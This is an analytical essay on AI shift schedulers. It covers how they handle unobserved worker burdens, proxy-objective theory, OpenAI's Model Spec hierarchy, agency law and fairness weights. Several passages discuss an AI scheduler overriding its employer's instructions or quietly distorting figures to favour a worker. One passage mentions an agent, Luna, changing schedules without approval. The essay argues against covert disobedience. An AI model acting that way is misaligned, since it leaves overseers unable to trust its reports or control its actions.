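# How an AI scheduler should weigh efficiency against worker preferences it cannot observe

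## The scheduling problem and what the scheduler cannot see

Staff scheduling means deciding who works when. The amount of work in a shop or a hospital varies through the week, the number of staff is limited, and the law and employment contracts restrict their hours. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to such decisions, have used a method called integer programming for this problem since 1954, according to *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024).

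Software of this general kind is now common. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 90% of managers in the United States say their firm provides at least one of 15 tools for "algorithmic management", meaning software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Elsewhere, the share ranges from 76% in Italy to 81% in France, except in Japan, where it is lower. The 15 tools include some for monitoring and evaluation as well as for allocating schedules and work activities, so these figures are an upper limit on the share of firms that leave scheduling to software.

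An AI scheduler assigns shifts or tasks to people. It may be an optimisation program, which searches possible schedules for the best one by some measure, a language model, or a language model that feeds an optimisation program. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, the scheduler is Luna, a language-model agent that manages the shop. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists staff schedules among the agent's daily decisions and mentions schedule changes that no human approved first.

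The scheduler's principal is whoever gives it instructions, usually an employer or a platform. An affected worker is someone who must live with the schedule but is not the principal. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but that Andon Labs, the company behind Luna, formally employs them. Andon Labs is the principal there, and the two workers are affected workers. A schedule's efficiency is its value to the principal, in sales, coverage or labour cost saved. An assignment's burden is the harm or inconvenience to the worker who gets it. A principal can usually put efficiency into figures, but much of the burden appears in no record.

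### What goes in and what comes out

A scheduler starts from a forecast of demand, because having too few staff at a busy hour loses output and having too many at a quiet one means paying wages for little work. It also needs a list of staff with their skills and contracts, the rules on hours and rest, and some record of when each person is available. It then produces a list of assignments. In the format that *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015) sets for competing programs, each assignment specifies a nurse, a day, a shift and the skill the nurse will use.

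Many schedules would satisfy the rules, so the program chooses among them using an objective function, a formula that gives every possible schedule a single number. The program looks for the schedule with the highest number, or the lowest if the number counts penalties. It ranks schedules only by this formula and excludes them only if they break the rules, which the field calls hard constraints.

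Designers differ a good deal in what they put into the formula. *A Mixed-integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (Gusmeroli and Bettinelli, 2024) minimises uncovered demand. The model in *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021), built for the City of Toronto, first finds the most demand that the available nurses can meet. It then picks, from the schedules that meet that much, the one that best fits the nurses' preferences, so preferences never reduce coverage. Ceschia and colleagues instead combine everything into one sum of penalties. Each nurse missing from the optimal staffing level adds 30 points and each unwanted shift adds 10, so three unwanted shifts count as much as one missing nurse.

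Language models have made such formulas easier to produce. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts the numbers from a plain-language description and expert-written templates turn them into an optimisation model. The system produced correct models for 90% of test problems, while the best method that asked a language model for the whole model in one step reached at most 55% in any trial. "Correct" here means faithful to the description, so a correct model still omits any preference that nobody wrote into the description.

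### Three workers and three shifts

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work in a shop, and each takes one of three weekend shifts. The table lists, in dollars, the sales each would make on each shift and the burden the night shift would place on each of them. The other two shifts place no burden on anyone.

| Worker | Saturday day | Saturday night | Sunday | Burden of the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 160 | 100 | 100 if she has a child to care for, 10 if not |
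| Ben | 100 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Chloe | 110 | 110 | 100 | 20 |

A burden of $100 can mean that Ana would need $100 in extra pay to be as content with the night shift as with another shift. The scheduler has no record of whether Ana has a child.

There are six possible schedules. These are the best ones for each choice of night worker:

| On the night | The other two | Total sales | Total burden |
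|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Chloe on Saturday day, Ben on Sunday | 370 | 100 or 10 |
| Ben | Chloe on Saturday day, Ana on Sunday | 330 | 20 |
| Chloe | Ana and Ben, either way round | 310 | 20 |

An optimiser that has only the sales figures assigns Ana to the night shift. Moving her there from a day shift adds $60 of sales, while moving Ben there adds $20, so total sales are $370 with Ana on the night shift and $330 with Ben. If the sales figures stay the same every weekend, after ten weekends Ana has worked ten nights and the others none. This happens without any rule that singles Ana out, because the calculation includes neither the burden column nor who worked the night shift in previous weeks.

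Designers can make a scheduler take past shifts into account. The nurse-scheduling model in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Problems* (2010) adds ten penalty points to any night pattern for a nurse who worked nights last week, and five for one who worked nights the week before that. It also carries part of the penalty for a bad week into the next. But someone had to decide that nights are a burden before the program could share them out.

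Scheduling by sales doesn't always hurt the best seller. In the late 2000s the clothing chain Ann Taylor used a system that gave its strongest sellers the busiest hours, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as also the most desirable. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workers with worse shifts than their colleagues were more likely to leave*, reports on a Harvard Business School working paper about nine restaurants, where better schedules tended to go to employees with higher sales per guest. But the shift when Ana sells the most may also be the one that is hardest on her.

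### Four gaps in the record

Even if the manager wants to treat the staff better, the scheduler may lack four pieces of information about a worker, and supplying one does not supply the next.

Availability is whether a person can work a shift at all. The Toronto model includes every nurse's availability and treats it separately from preference. In the shop, all three workers are available for all three shifts, so even a complete record of availability does not change the schedule.

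A worker's preferences also have an ordering, meaning which shifts they would take over which others. Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank the night shift last and are indifferent between the other two. Ana's ranking is the same whether the night shift costs her $10 or $100, so the manager could collect an honest ranking from everyone and still have no reason to move her.

The two cases differ in the strength of the preferences, meaning how much worse the night is for one person than for another. Many standard models cannot represent this. In the nurse competition, a request consists of a name, a day and a shift to avoid, and breaking any request adds the same 10-point penalty. If all three workers in the shop ask to avoid the night, someone's request has to be refused. The penalty is 10 whoever it is, so the choice again depends on the sales figures. *A Greedy Double Swap Heuristic for Nurse Scheduling*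 (2012) also assumes the same set of penalties for all nurses. It acknowledges that some nurses prefer nights, and predicts that individual penalties would almost certainly give better schedules.

Words like "strongly" help only partly, because the program still has to turn them into numbers. Suppose "slightly prefers" counts as 1, "prefers" as 2 and "strongly prefers" as 3. Letting down four people with slight preferences (4 points) is then worse than letting down one person with a strong preference (3 points). If "strongly prefers" counts as 5 instead, letting down the one person is worse, even though the phrases are still ranked in the same order. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) tested how well language models handle this step. It took 15 nurse-scheduling problems with known penalty weights, replaced the weights with phrases of this kind, and checked whether the resulting schedules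 were optimal under the original weights. The two best methods succeeded on 9 of the 15, and one of them missed the other six by only one or two penalty points. But the weights came from the benchmark, so a test of this design can't show how much a real nurse's "strongly" should count.

Finally, the scheduler cannot see the reasons for workers' preferences. In the shop, Ana's reason determines how strong her preference is. The night shift costs her $100 if she has a child to care for and $10 if she doesn't. Knowing the reason also helps the manager predict preferences that nobody has asked about. If childcare is the problem, a very early start may be as bad as a night shift, and a free evening on another day doesn't make up for it. The reason also gives the manager some idea of when the problem might end, and it can show that a schedule affects people who are not on the staff. The Shift Project's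 *Shift Newsletter 15* (2026) summarises one study in which precarious schedules were associated with more stress for parents and less time with their children, and another in which children of parents with unstable schedules had more wheezing episodes and more emergency visits for asthma.

A hidden preference is one the scheduler has no record of, including what the worker wants from a schedule, how strongly, and why. Ana's case is mild because the manager has two definite possibilities to choose between.

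### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued informally that a system optimising only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this idea and proved theorems about it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the principal values several attributes, each of which has a minimum value. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The principal gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

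Their first theorem states that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the optimisation could not yet have settled.

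The gains might still be worth the losses to the principal. The second theorem gives the condition under which they are not. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Total value then falls below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The principal values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops.

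These results rest on strong assumptions. Every attribute must use up the shared resource, the proxy must always reward increases in the attributes it mentions, and the optimiser must run to the end with the same proxy. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, wrote that the first of these conditions was "doing a lot of work" and that the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real learning problem. Another objected that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test the objective before relying on it.

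In the shop, Ana's night brings in the most sales, and the sales optimiser picks it whether or not she has a child, because its inputs are the same in both cases. That schedule places the highest burden on the workers if she has a child, 100 against 20, and the lowest if she doesn't, 10 against 20. The theorem gives good reason to expect damage where an omitted interest competes with the stated one, but it assumes this competition rather than establishing it.

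Later work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target, describes the range of outcomes more explicitly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the true goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy. As selection on the proxy gets harsher, the goal may climb to its maximum, stop responding or get worse. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and they conclude that the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a limit. That worry has less force for a shop with six possible schedules, because a manager who had the right figure for Ana's burden could compare all six by hand.

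A more important limit for scheduling is that the principal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model values the omitted attributes. They leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Ana values her evenings, but the shop may not. If it cares only about sales, it gets what it wants when she works every night, so the theorem gives it no reason to change anything.

A schedule that burdens a worker can also cost the employer money, though, if the worker quits. Nordqvist reports that in the restaurant study, workers with poor schedules had a predicted 5.10% chance of leaving within two weeks when their colleagues had better schedules, and a 2.61% chance when their colleagues' schedules were also poor. The data cover 1,189 employees and about 167,000 shifts, but they show an association, which other differences between the restaurants or workers may partly explain. If the effect is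 real, it applies to Ana, who works every night while her two colleagues work no nights, and the shop's own objective should include the cost of replacing her.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the machine hold the unmentioned attributes at their starting values, or that the principal watch the results and revise the proxy at regular intervals. A NeurIPS reviewer replied that the second remedy presupposes knowledge of what people value most, which is what the principal could not write down. In the shop, both remedies require missing information. The scheduler would need a figure for Ana's burden in order to hold it steady. The manager would have to notice that something was wrong before revising the proxy, but the sales report would show $370 whether or not Ana has a child.

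## Whose instructions and whose interests count

Following someone's instructions is different from taking their interests into account. A taxi driver takes directions only from the passenger but still brakes for pedestrians. Ana didn't hire the scheduler and can't give it orders, so it isn't obvious that it should do anything about how hard the night shift is for her, even if it could tell. A designer therefore has to decide who may instruct the scheduler, and then what it may do for other people while carrying out those instructions.

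### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI publishes rules on this for its own language models in the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the latest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new and previous versions, lists five levels for the rules. Nothing anyone says in a conversation can override a root rule. Only OpenAI can change a system rule. A developer, a company that builds a product on the model, can change developer rules. A user can override a user rule only by saying so explicitly, while a guideline can be overridden whenever the context makes clear that it should be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the versions and finds this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

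Suppose a software company builds the shop's scheduler on one of these models. The company is then the developer, the manager is the user, and Ana is neither. If she emails the shop to ask for no more nights and the scheduler reads the inbox, her request has no authority under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The model doesn't follow instructions it finds in such material unless someone with authority has told it to, which the manager could do in one sentence. If the shop let staff talk to the scheduler directly, Ana would be a user too, but the developer's instructions would still outrank hers.

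Before the model acts on its own, OpenAI's 2025 version requires the model and the user to share a clear understanding of its "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model has to stop and ask. It also has an end time, when the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not step outside the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. For the shop, the scope might let the scheduler assign weekend shifts but require it to ask before changing a schedule that staff have already seen. At Andon Market, such a scope would settle in advance whether Luna may change schedules without a human's approval.

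Within the scope, the 2025 version calls for approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users, and easy to reverse where possible. This was a root rule in 2025 and became a user rule in the 2026 version. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user more than the request naturally implies, or that are worse for other people than social norms allow. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference. The 2025 text partly supports that assessment, since the scope already determined which side effects were acceptable. Either way, a manager who explicitly says that Ana may work every night has given that permission.

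The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also makes "care" one of its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as considering the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

These rules give Ana's interests some weight but don't settle her case. The side-effects rule doesn't specify how much inconvenience to a non-user outweighs a given gain to the user. The examples in the 2025 version include spending money, sending emails and deleting files, and none is a hardship that an employer's decision imposes on an employee. Ana's night may not even be a side effect, because the manager asked for a schedule and any schedule assigns someone to the night. Mowshowitz raises a similar doubt about another rule, under which the model treats side effects as real even in apparent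 tests, and asks why it doesn't mention direct effects.

Social norms don't settle the matter either. Shops routinely give people night shifts, so one night is normal, but it is arguable whether someone should work ten in a row while two colleagues work none. A shop also can't assume that the model follows OpenAI's rulebook. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook.

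### What agency law adds

The law has long set similar rules for agents, people who agree to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, as a shop manager does for the owner. Riedl and Desai (2025) apply this law to AI agents in *AI Agents and the Law*. They find that lawyers and computer scientists handle incomplete instructions in much the same way. A human agent has implied authority to do what the principal would reasonably want done to carry out an instruction, and computer scientists try to align a system with goals that its designers could only partly specify. But Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have given too little thought to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent, both central to agency law.

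An agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience to lawful instructions, and the facts the principal would want. Its duties to third parties are narrower. It may not deceive or otherwise wrong them, even if the principal orders it to. But it doesn't have to balance their interests against the principal's, so a buyer's agent doesn't wrong the seller of a house by negotiating a low price.

The shop's scheduler owes loyalty to the manager, so it can't secretly work for Ana. Its duty to inform means telling the manager about her ten nights in a row if the manager would want to know. The rule on third parties forbids it from telling Ana that it considered her request when it didn't. None of these duties entitles her to a better shift. Ana is an unusual third party because she works for the shop, and employment law gives her most of her protection.

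The scheduler has no legal duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Agency law can still guide the scheduler's design, but only people and companies can be liable.

### Serving the employer within the law

One view is that the scheduler should follow the employer's instructions wherever the law allows, and leave workers' interests to wages, unions and legislation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a general argument for this kind of restraint. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

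If one company's model wrote the schedules for ten thousand shops, any priority it gave to parents over other workers would amount to a labour policy that nobody voted for. A legislature can set such a policy and a union can bargain for one, but both have to answer to the people they represent.

In the shop, this scheduler gives Ana the night shift every weekend, as long as no law or contract limits her nights. A defender of this view can say that her pay already compensates her. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that disagreeable work has to pay more, and economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. If the night shift is bad, people will refuse it until the employer offers enough.

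The argument works under the right conditions. Suppose the manager offers the night to whoever will take it for extra pay. Ben and Chloe would each want $20. With Ben on the night, the shop would keep $310 of its $330 in sales. If Ana has a child, she would want $100, leaving the shop $270 of its $370 in sales, so the manager would choose Ben. If Ana has no child, she would accept $10 and the shop would keep $360, so the manager would choose her. Either way, the manager picks the schedule with the best total, counting burdens in full, without needing to care about anyone's evenings.

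But this depends on two things that many jobs lack: extra pay for the particular shift, and the worker's freedom to turn that shift down. If Ana earns the same wage on every shift and the scheduler assigns her the night shift without letting her refuse, the shop's accounts won't reflect her burden.

Weak bargaining power can stop Ana from changing that. If losing the job would be worse for her than working nights, she will work them for no extra pay. Her staying then shows that the job is better than her alternatives, but it doesn't show whether the wage makes up for the burden of the nights. The restaurant study that Nordqvist reports suggests that she is more likely to quit, which would be a loss for the shop. But the size of that loss depends on how hard she is to replace, which may have little to do with how hard the nights are on her.

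Her contract is also incomplete, meaning it doesn't specify what happens in every circumstance. A typical employment contract leaves the exact hours to the employer because nobody can list them years ahead. If Ana signed before she had a child, her burden has since risen from $10 to $100, and no clause adjusts her pay. She could ask for a new contract, but that brings back the problem of her bargaining power.

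The wage argument is strong for a shop that pays a premium for night shifts and lets staff decline them. If a shop doesn't do both, the scheduler has no good reason to assume that wages already compensate workers for the burden of working nights.

### Breaking near-ties and telling the employer

A scheduler can also serve the employer while giving workers' interests limited weight. When several schedules are nearly equal in efficiency, it picks the one that is easiest on the staff. If helping a worker would mean a larger loss of efficiency, it reports the trade-off and lets the employer decide.

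The first part doesn't help Ana. The six possible schedules bring in sales of $370, $360, $330, $320, $310 and $310. If the manager counts anything within 5% of the maximum as equal, only the top two qualify, and Ana works the night in both. The best schedule with Ben on the night brings in $40 less than the maximum, or about 11%, and few managers would call that a tie. A larger business with thousands of possible schedules should have more near-ties, which would make this rule more useful.

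The scheduler might help Ana by telling the manager that she has worked the last ten weekend nights, that giving Ben the next one would cost about $40 in sales, and that nobody has asked her how much the nights bother her. All of this comes from the scheduler's own records, so it doesn't need to know whether she has a child. The manager can then ask Ana about the nights, offer her extra pay, give the next one to Ben, or change nothing.

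This approach fits both OpenAI's Model Spec and agency law. The 2025 version of the Spec compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back against a request but respects the user's final decision. Under the 2026 version, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, the model should briefly point out important trade-offs when the user is likely to want to compare them. Under agency law, a human agent would owe the principal this kind of information.

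Its weakness is that the manager can ignore the report, especially if warnings are frequent. The 2025 version warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can lead them to approve everything out of habit. The scheduler should therefore mention Ana's night shifts to the manager when the pattern becomes unusual or the cost of changing it falls, rather than every Friday.

### Giving workers weight of their own

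Others think the scheduler should count workers' interests whatever the employer says. The night is just as hard on Ana when her manager doesn't care about it. She can't switch to a different scheduler, and she has no say in which one the shop buys. They also argue that human supervisors have often used discretion, letting people swap shifts or quietly sparing someone a bad week, and that a perfectly obedient scheduler would remove that discretion.

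Everyone in this debate accepts some limits on the principal's authority. The Model Spec, for example, already has root rules that protect outsiders from users. People disagree about whether such limits should also protect a worker's evenings from an employer's orders.

If the scheduler counts a dollar of burden the same as a dollar of sales, this view gives good results in the shop when the facts are known. If Ana has a child, the night is worth $270 after her burden if she works it and $310 if Ben does, so Ben gets it. If she doesn't have a child, the night is worth $360 with Ana working, so she keeps it. But the scheduler doesn't know whether she has a child, so if it gives Ben the night, it may be giving up $40 of the shop's sales to spare Ana a $10 burden.

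The main objection is that the scheduler would impose its own values on the employer. Similarly, the 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone really wants or what society should choose.

Supporters of independent weight can reply that the scheduler can apply this weight openly, by publishing it before anyone buys the scheduler and showing next to each schedule how many sales were lost because of it. They can add that a scheduler that considers only sales isn't neutral, because somebody chose to give Ana's burden a weight of zero.

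I think disclosure answers the charge of deception but not the whole objection.

If the manager reads the figures and says no, a scheduler that still gives Ben the night is openly imposing its values. Independent weight is easier to defend when it is set by a source with the standing to bind the employer, such as a legislature, a union contract, or a software company that sells its scheduler only with a limit on consecutive nights and tells buyers so. In the Model Spec's ranking, the software company's limit is a developer instruction, which the manager can't override, though the shop can buy a different product.

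### Four instructions

The best default for a scheduler without such a limit is to break near-ties in workers' favour and report the other cases. This respects the manager's authority without assuming that wages already compensate workers for the burden. The scheduler first checks whether an instruction is lawful, then whether it explicitly mentions workers, and applies the default to anything the instruction doesn't specify.

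Suppose the manager asks only for next weekend's schedule and says nothing about workers. The scheduler must infer what the manager would want, as a human agent with implied authority would. Most managers want sales but would rather not wear out an employee for a trivial gain. When two schedules are about equally good for the business, the scheduler therefore chooses the one that is better for workers. Before issuing the schedule, it also tells the manager about Ana's ten nights and the $40. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the scheduler needs a weight for workers' interests that somebody set in advance. If the manager keeps Ana on the night this once, the scheduler shouldn't treat that decision as a standing order. According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 Model Spec requires the model to keep what a user said separate from what it inferred.

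**The manager says "minimise cost".** If all three workers earn the same wage, all six schedules have the same wage cost, so the literal instruction doesn't settle which to use. Giving Chloe the night would obey it but lose the shop $60 in sales, which the manager surely didn't intend. The sensible reading is that money comes first, so Ana stays on the night unless the manager decides otherwise. The scheduler still breaks near-ties in the workers' favour. It still reports Ana's ten nights, because an instruction about cost isn't explicit permission to put an unusual burden on one person. It should also include the likely cost of replacing her in its calculation.

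**The manager says to ignore staff requests.** This order is explicit and mostly lawful, so the scheduler states once what problems it expects the order to cause, and then follows it. It doesn't distort the sales figures to get Ana the night off, and if she asks, it doesn't pretend that her request counted. People who think workers' interests should count independently of the manager's instructions will find this hard to accept, since workers most need protection from a manager who gives such an order. But if the scheduler quietly disobeyed, the manager couldn't trust any of its figures, including the ones that might have helped Ana. The scheduler still has to read every request before setting any aside, because some carry legal rights, such as a request for a change of hours because of a disability.

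**The manager gives an unlawful order.** Suppose Ana has complained about unpaid overtime, and the manager tells the scheduler to keep her on nights as punishment. US federal law forbids this kind of retaliation. Under agency law, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec puts more emphasis on violations of the law in explaining the purpose of root rules. The scheduler should refuse and say why. It should not report the manager to the authorities on its own initiative, since the 2025 version rules out acting as an enforcer of laws.

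But refusing the order is not enough, because if the scheduler goes back to maximising sales, it puts Ana on the night anyway and the manager gets the punishment he asked for. The same schedule can be lawful when the reason is sales and unlawful when the reason is revenge, so a check on the finished schedule would miss the problem. The scheduler should hold back Ana's assignment and pass the decision to someone above the manager, through a channel the shop's owner has set up for this purpose.

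## Setting the weight when preferences are unknown

If the manager hasn't answered by the time the schedule is due, the scheduler has to weigh $40 of sales against a burden it can't observe. To do that, it needs a worker weight, λ, which is the number of dollars of efficiency it will give up to spare workers one dollar of burden. If λ is 0, only sales count, and if λ is 1, a dollar of burden counts the same as a dollar of sales.

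Because the scheduler doesn't know Ana's burden, it uses the expected burden, which is the average of the possible burdens weighted by how likely each one is. It then picks the schedule with the highest value of

efficiency − λ × expected burden.

### From a probability to a schedule

Let p be the probability that Ana has a child, so that the night costs her $100 rather than $10. Her expected burden is 100p + 10(1 − p), which comes to 10 + 90p. The schedule with Ana on the night then scores 370 − λ(10 + 90p), and the one with Ben scores 330 − 20λ. Chloe has the same burden as Ben and sells less, so she never gets the night under this formula. Ben gets it when

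λ(90p − 10) > 40.

The left side is the weight times the burden the move is expected to save, and the right side is the sales it costs. At λ = 1, Ben gets the night when p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

The threshold for moving Ana is a little above one half because moving her needlessly loses slightly more than wrongly leaving her on the night. Counting sales and burden together, moving her when she has no child loses $50 of value, and leaving her when she has one loses $40. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, use the term regret for this kind of loss, which comes from acting on a prediction instead of the truth.

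The threshold depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Ben gets the night when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 10 | 16% |
| as high as you like | 11% |

At λ = 0.5 or below, Ana stays on the night shift even if p, the scheduler's estimate of the probability that she has a child, is 100%. If p is below 11%, she stays on it at any λ, because her expected burden is lower than Ben's $20. A scheduler that gives worker preferences a high weight can therefore still assign the night shift to the wrong person if p is badly wrong.

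### Arguments over the size of λ

An employer can make a good case for a weight below 1. The till measures sales, but the burden is a guess that nobody can check. A shop that gives up $40 every weekend based on such guesses may lose out to one that doesn't. The cost of replacing Ana shouldn't affect λ, because efficiency already includes it.

The usual economic argument is for λ = 1, which maximizes the combined value to shop and staff. It also gives the same schedule that the shop would reach if it had to pay extra for the night and workers could refuse. But when the shop pays nothing extra, the combined value can rise while Ana ends up worse off. Workers can therefore argue for a weight above 1, because they bear the burden and receive none of the added sales.

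Part of this disagreement may be about units. If a shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, the $40 in sales it loses by moving Ana is only $16 of profit. A manager who values a dollar of profit and a dollar of burden equally should then set λ at 2.5 in a formula that uses sales, and Ben gets the night once p is above 29%.

A reasonable starting point is to give workers' burden a weight (λ) of 1 against profit, because anyone who wants a different number then has to give a reason. If the shop already pays a night premium, the designer can subtract it from the burden instead of lowering λ.

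### Why ignorance can favour equal shares

Sometimes the scheduler has no information that distinguishes one worker's preferences from another's. The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that such ignorance is a reason to divide income equally. His argument, best known through critics such as Friedman (1947) in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, also applies to burdens, with the signs reversed.

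Suppose Dana and Eli clean the same offices and have to share four night shifts a month. One of them minds nights twice as much as the other, but the scheduler has no idea which. Each extra night is worse than the one before, as it would be if lost sleep built up. For the worker who minds nights less, the first is as bad as losing $10, the second $20, the third $30 and the fourth $40. For the other, the figures are $20, $40, $60 and $80.

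With two nights each, the total burden is $90 whoever is hardier. If the scheduler moves one night from Eli to Dana and Dana is the hardier one, her third night adds $30 and Eli is spared $40, so the total falls by $10. If Dana is the one who minds more, her third night adds $60 and Eli is spared $20, so the total rises by $40. Lerner treats the two cases as equally likely, so the move adds $15 on average.

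| Split of the four nights | Total if the hardier worker does more | Total if the other does more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 and 1 | 80 | 130 | 105 |
| 4 and 0 | 100 | 200 | 150 |

The same reasoning applies to any number of workers. If any given set of preferences is as likely to belong to one worker as to another, the same number of nights places the same expected burden on each of them, and each extra night adds more to that burden than the one before. When one worker has at least two more nights than another, moving a night from the first to the second therefore lowers the expected total burden. That total is lowest when the nights are shared as equally as possible.

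Friedman showed that the argument doesn't need equal ignorance. If an employer assigns nights without regard to how much people mind them, then in a large workforce, groups sorted by how much they mind nights will all have the same average number of nights. Equal shares are best within each group because its members are alike, and since every group has the same average, this gives everyone in the workforce an equal share.

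One condition Friedman listed for the argument is that a person's satisfaction depends only on what that person gets. The restaurant study suggests that workers also react to their colleagues' schedules, but this strengthens the case for equal sharing.

### Sen's version and the objections

Lerner's step from "no idea" to "equally likely" has drawn the most criticism. The economist Ian Little replied in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow" (recounted in Stewart, *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, 2021). Even *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007), which extends Lerner's theorem, calls this step the most controversial assumption.

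Sen's *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution* (1973) gives a version that uses no probabilities. It assumes only that any worker might have any of the possible sets of costs. The planner finds the highest total cost each split could produce and picks the split where that figure is lowest, a rule called maximin. For Dana and Eli, that figure is $90 with equal shares and $130 or $200 with the other splits, so the planner again chooses equal shares.

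However, maximin does not depend on how likely the worst case is. In the shop at λ = 1, the lowest possible value is $270 if Ana works the night and $310 if Ben does. Maximin therefore gives Ben the night even if there is only a 1% chance that Ana has a child. At 1%, Ana's expected burden is $10.90, so giving Ben the night raises the expected burden, and it also loses $40 of sales.

Stewart represented complete ignorance as the set of all possible probabilities and applied several decision rules to it. Equal division was acceptable under most of the rules, but splitting $100 into $99.75 and 25 cents was also acceptable under several, so ignorance alone seems to permit equal shares without requiring them.

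Friedman's main objection concerns what happens once preferences are known. If the scheduler learned that Dana was the hardier one, the lowest total would be $80, with three nights for Dana and one for Eli, so Dana would get extra nights for coping well. Friedman imagined a hundred Americans so good at enjoying money that maximising total satisfaction would mean giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the person next best at it, and asked whether Lerner would accept that. Friedman concluded that equality is a more basic value than total satisfaction. If that is right, a scheduler shouldn't drop equal shares as soon as it learns who minds nights least.

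The argument also fails if the first night is the hardest. A parent may have to find a regular sitter before working any nights. Suppose the first night costs either worker $60 and each later one $10. The four nights then cost $90 in total if one worker does them all, and $140 if each worker does two. Equal sharing might still be fairer, but somebody would have to defend it on grounds of fairness.

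Lerner assumed that the total doesn't depend on how people share it, and accepted some inequality when it does. The weighted objective determines how much. Moving from two nights each to three for Dana and one for Eli adds $15 of expected burden, and giving Dana all four adds another $45. Suppose Dana gets $40 more work done per night than Eli, the same gap as between Ana and Ben. At λ = 1, she should work three nights and Eli one. At λ = 3, they should work two each, because the first move's added burden counts as $45, more than the $40 gain. The scheduler should therefore start from equal sharing and depart from it only when the gain exceeds the weighted increase in expected burden.

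### Four ways to put concern for workers into the program

To use **a single λ**, a designer must choose its value and estimate the probability and dollar value of each possible burden. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, point out that such weights are hard to interpret, especially when fairness and efficiency are in different units. Expressing both in dollars removes much of that difficulty. A more serious problem is that the formula adds up burdens regardless of who bears them. If Ana has no child, the night burdens her less than anyone else, so she stays on it every weekend whatever the value of λ. A designer can reduce this problem by counting each additional night as a greater burden than the last, as in Dana and Eli's case.

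**Alpha-fairness** gives priority to whoever is worse off. Engineers first used it to share capacity on computer networks. If u stands for how well off each worker ends up, the program maximises

the sum of u^(1−α) / (1−α), or the sum of log u when α = 1.

At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts, which is a form of maximin that compares people instead of possible worlds. Chen and Hooker show that for values of α in between, a dollar for one person counts as much as (u_j/u_i)^α dollars for another, where u_i is the first person's level and u_j is the second's. If Ben is twice as well off as Ana, a dollar for her counts as much as two for him at α = 1 and four at α = 2.

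Suppose Ana has no child, but after ten weekends of nights her job is worth only $50 a week more to her than her best alternative. Ben's is worth $120 more to him. Another night would reduce that margin by $10 for her or $20 for him. Maximising the sum gives the night to Ana, since that leaves 40 + 120 = 160 instead of 50 + 100 = 150. At α = 1, the rule amounts to maximising the product, and 50 × 100 = 5,000 is more than 40 × 120 = 4,800, so Ben gets the night.

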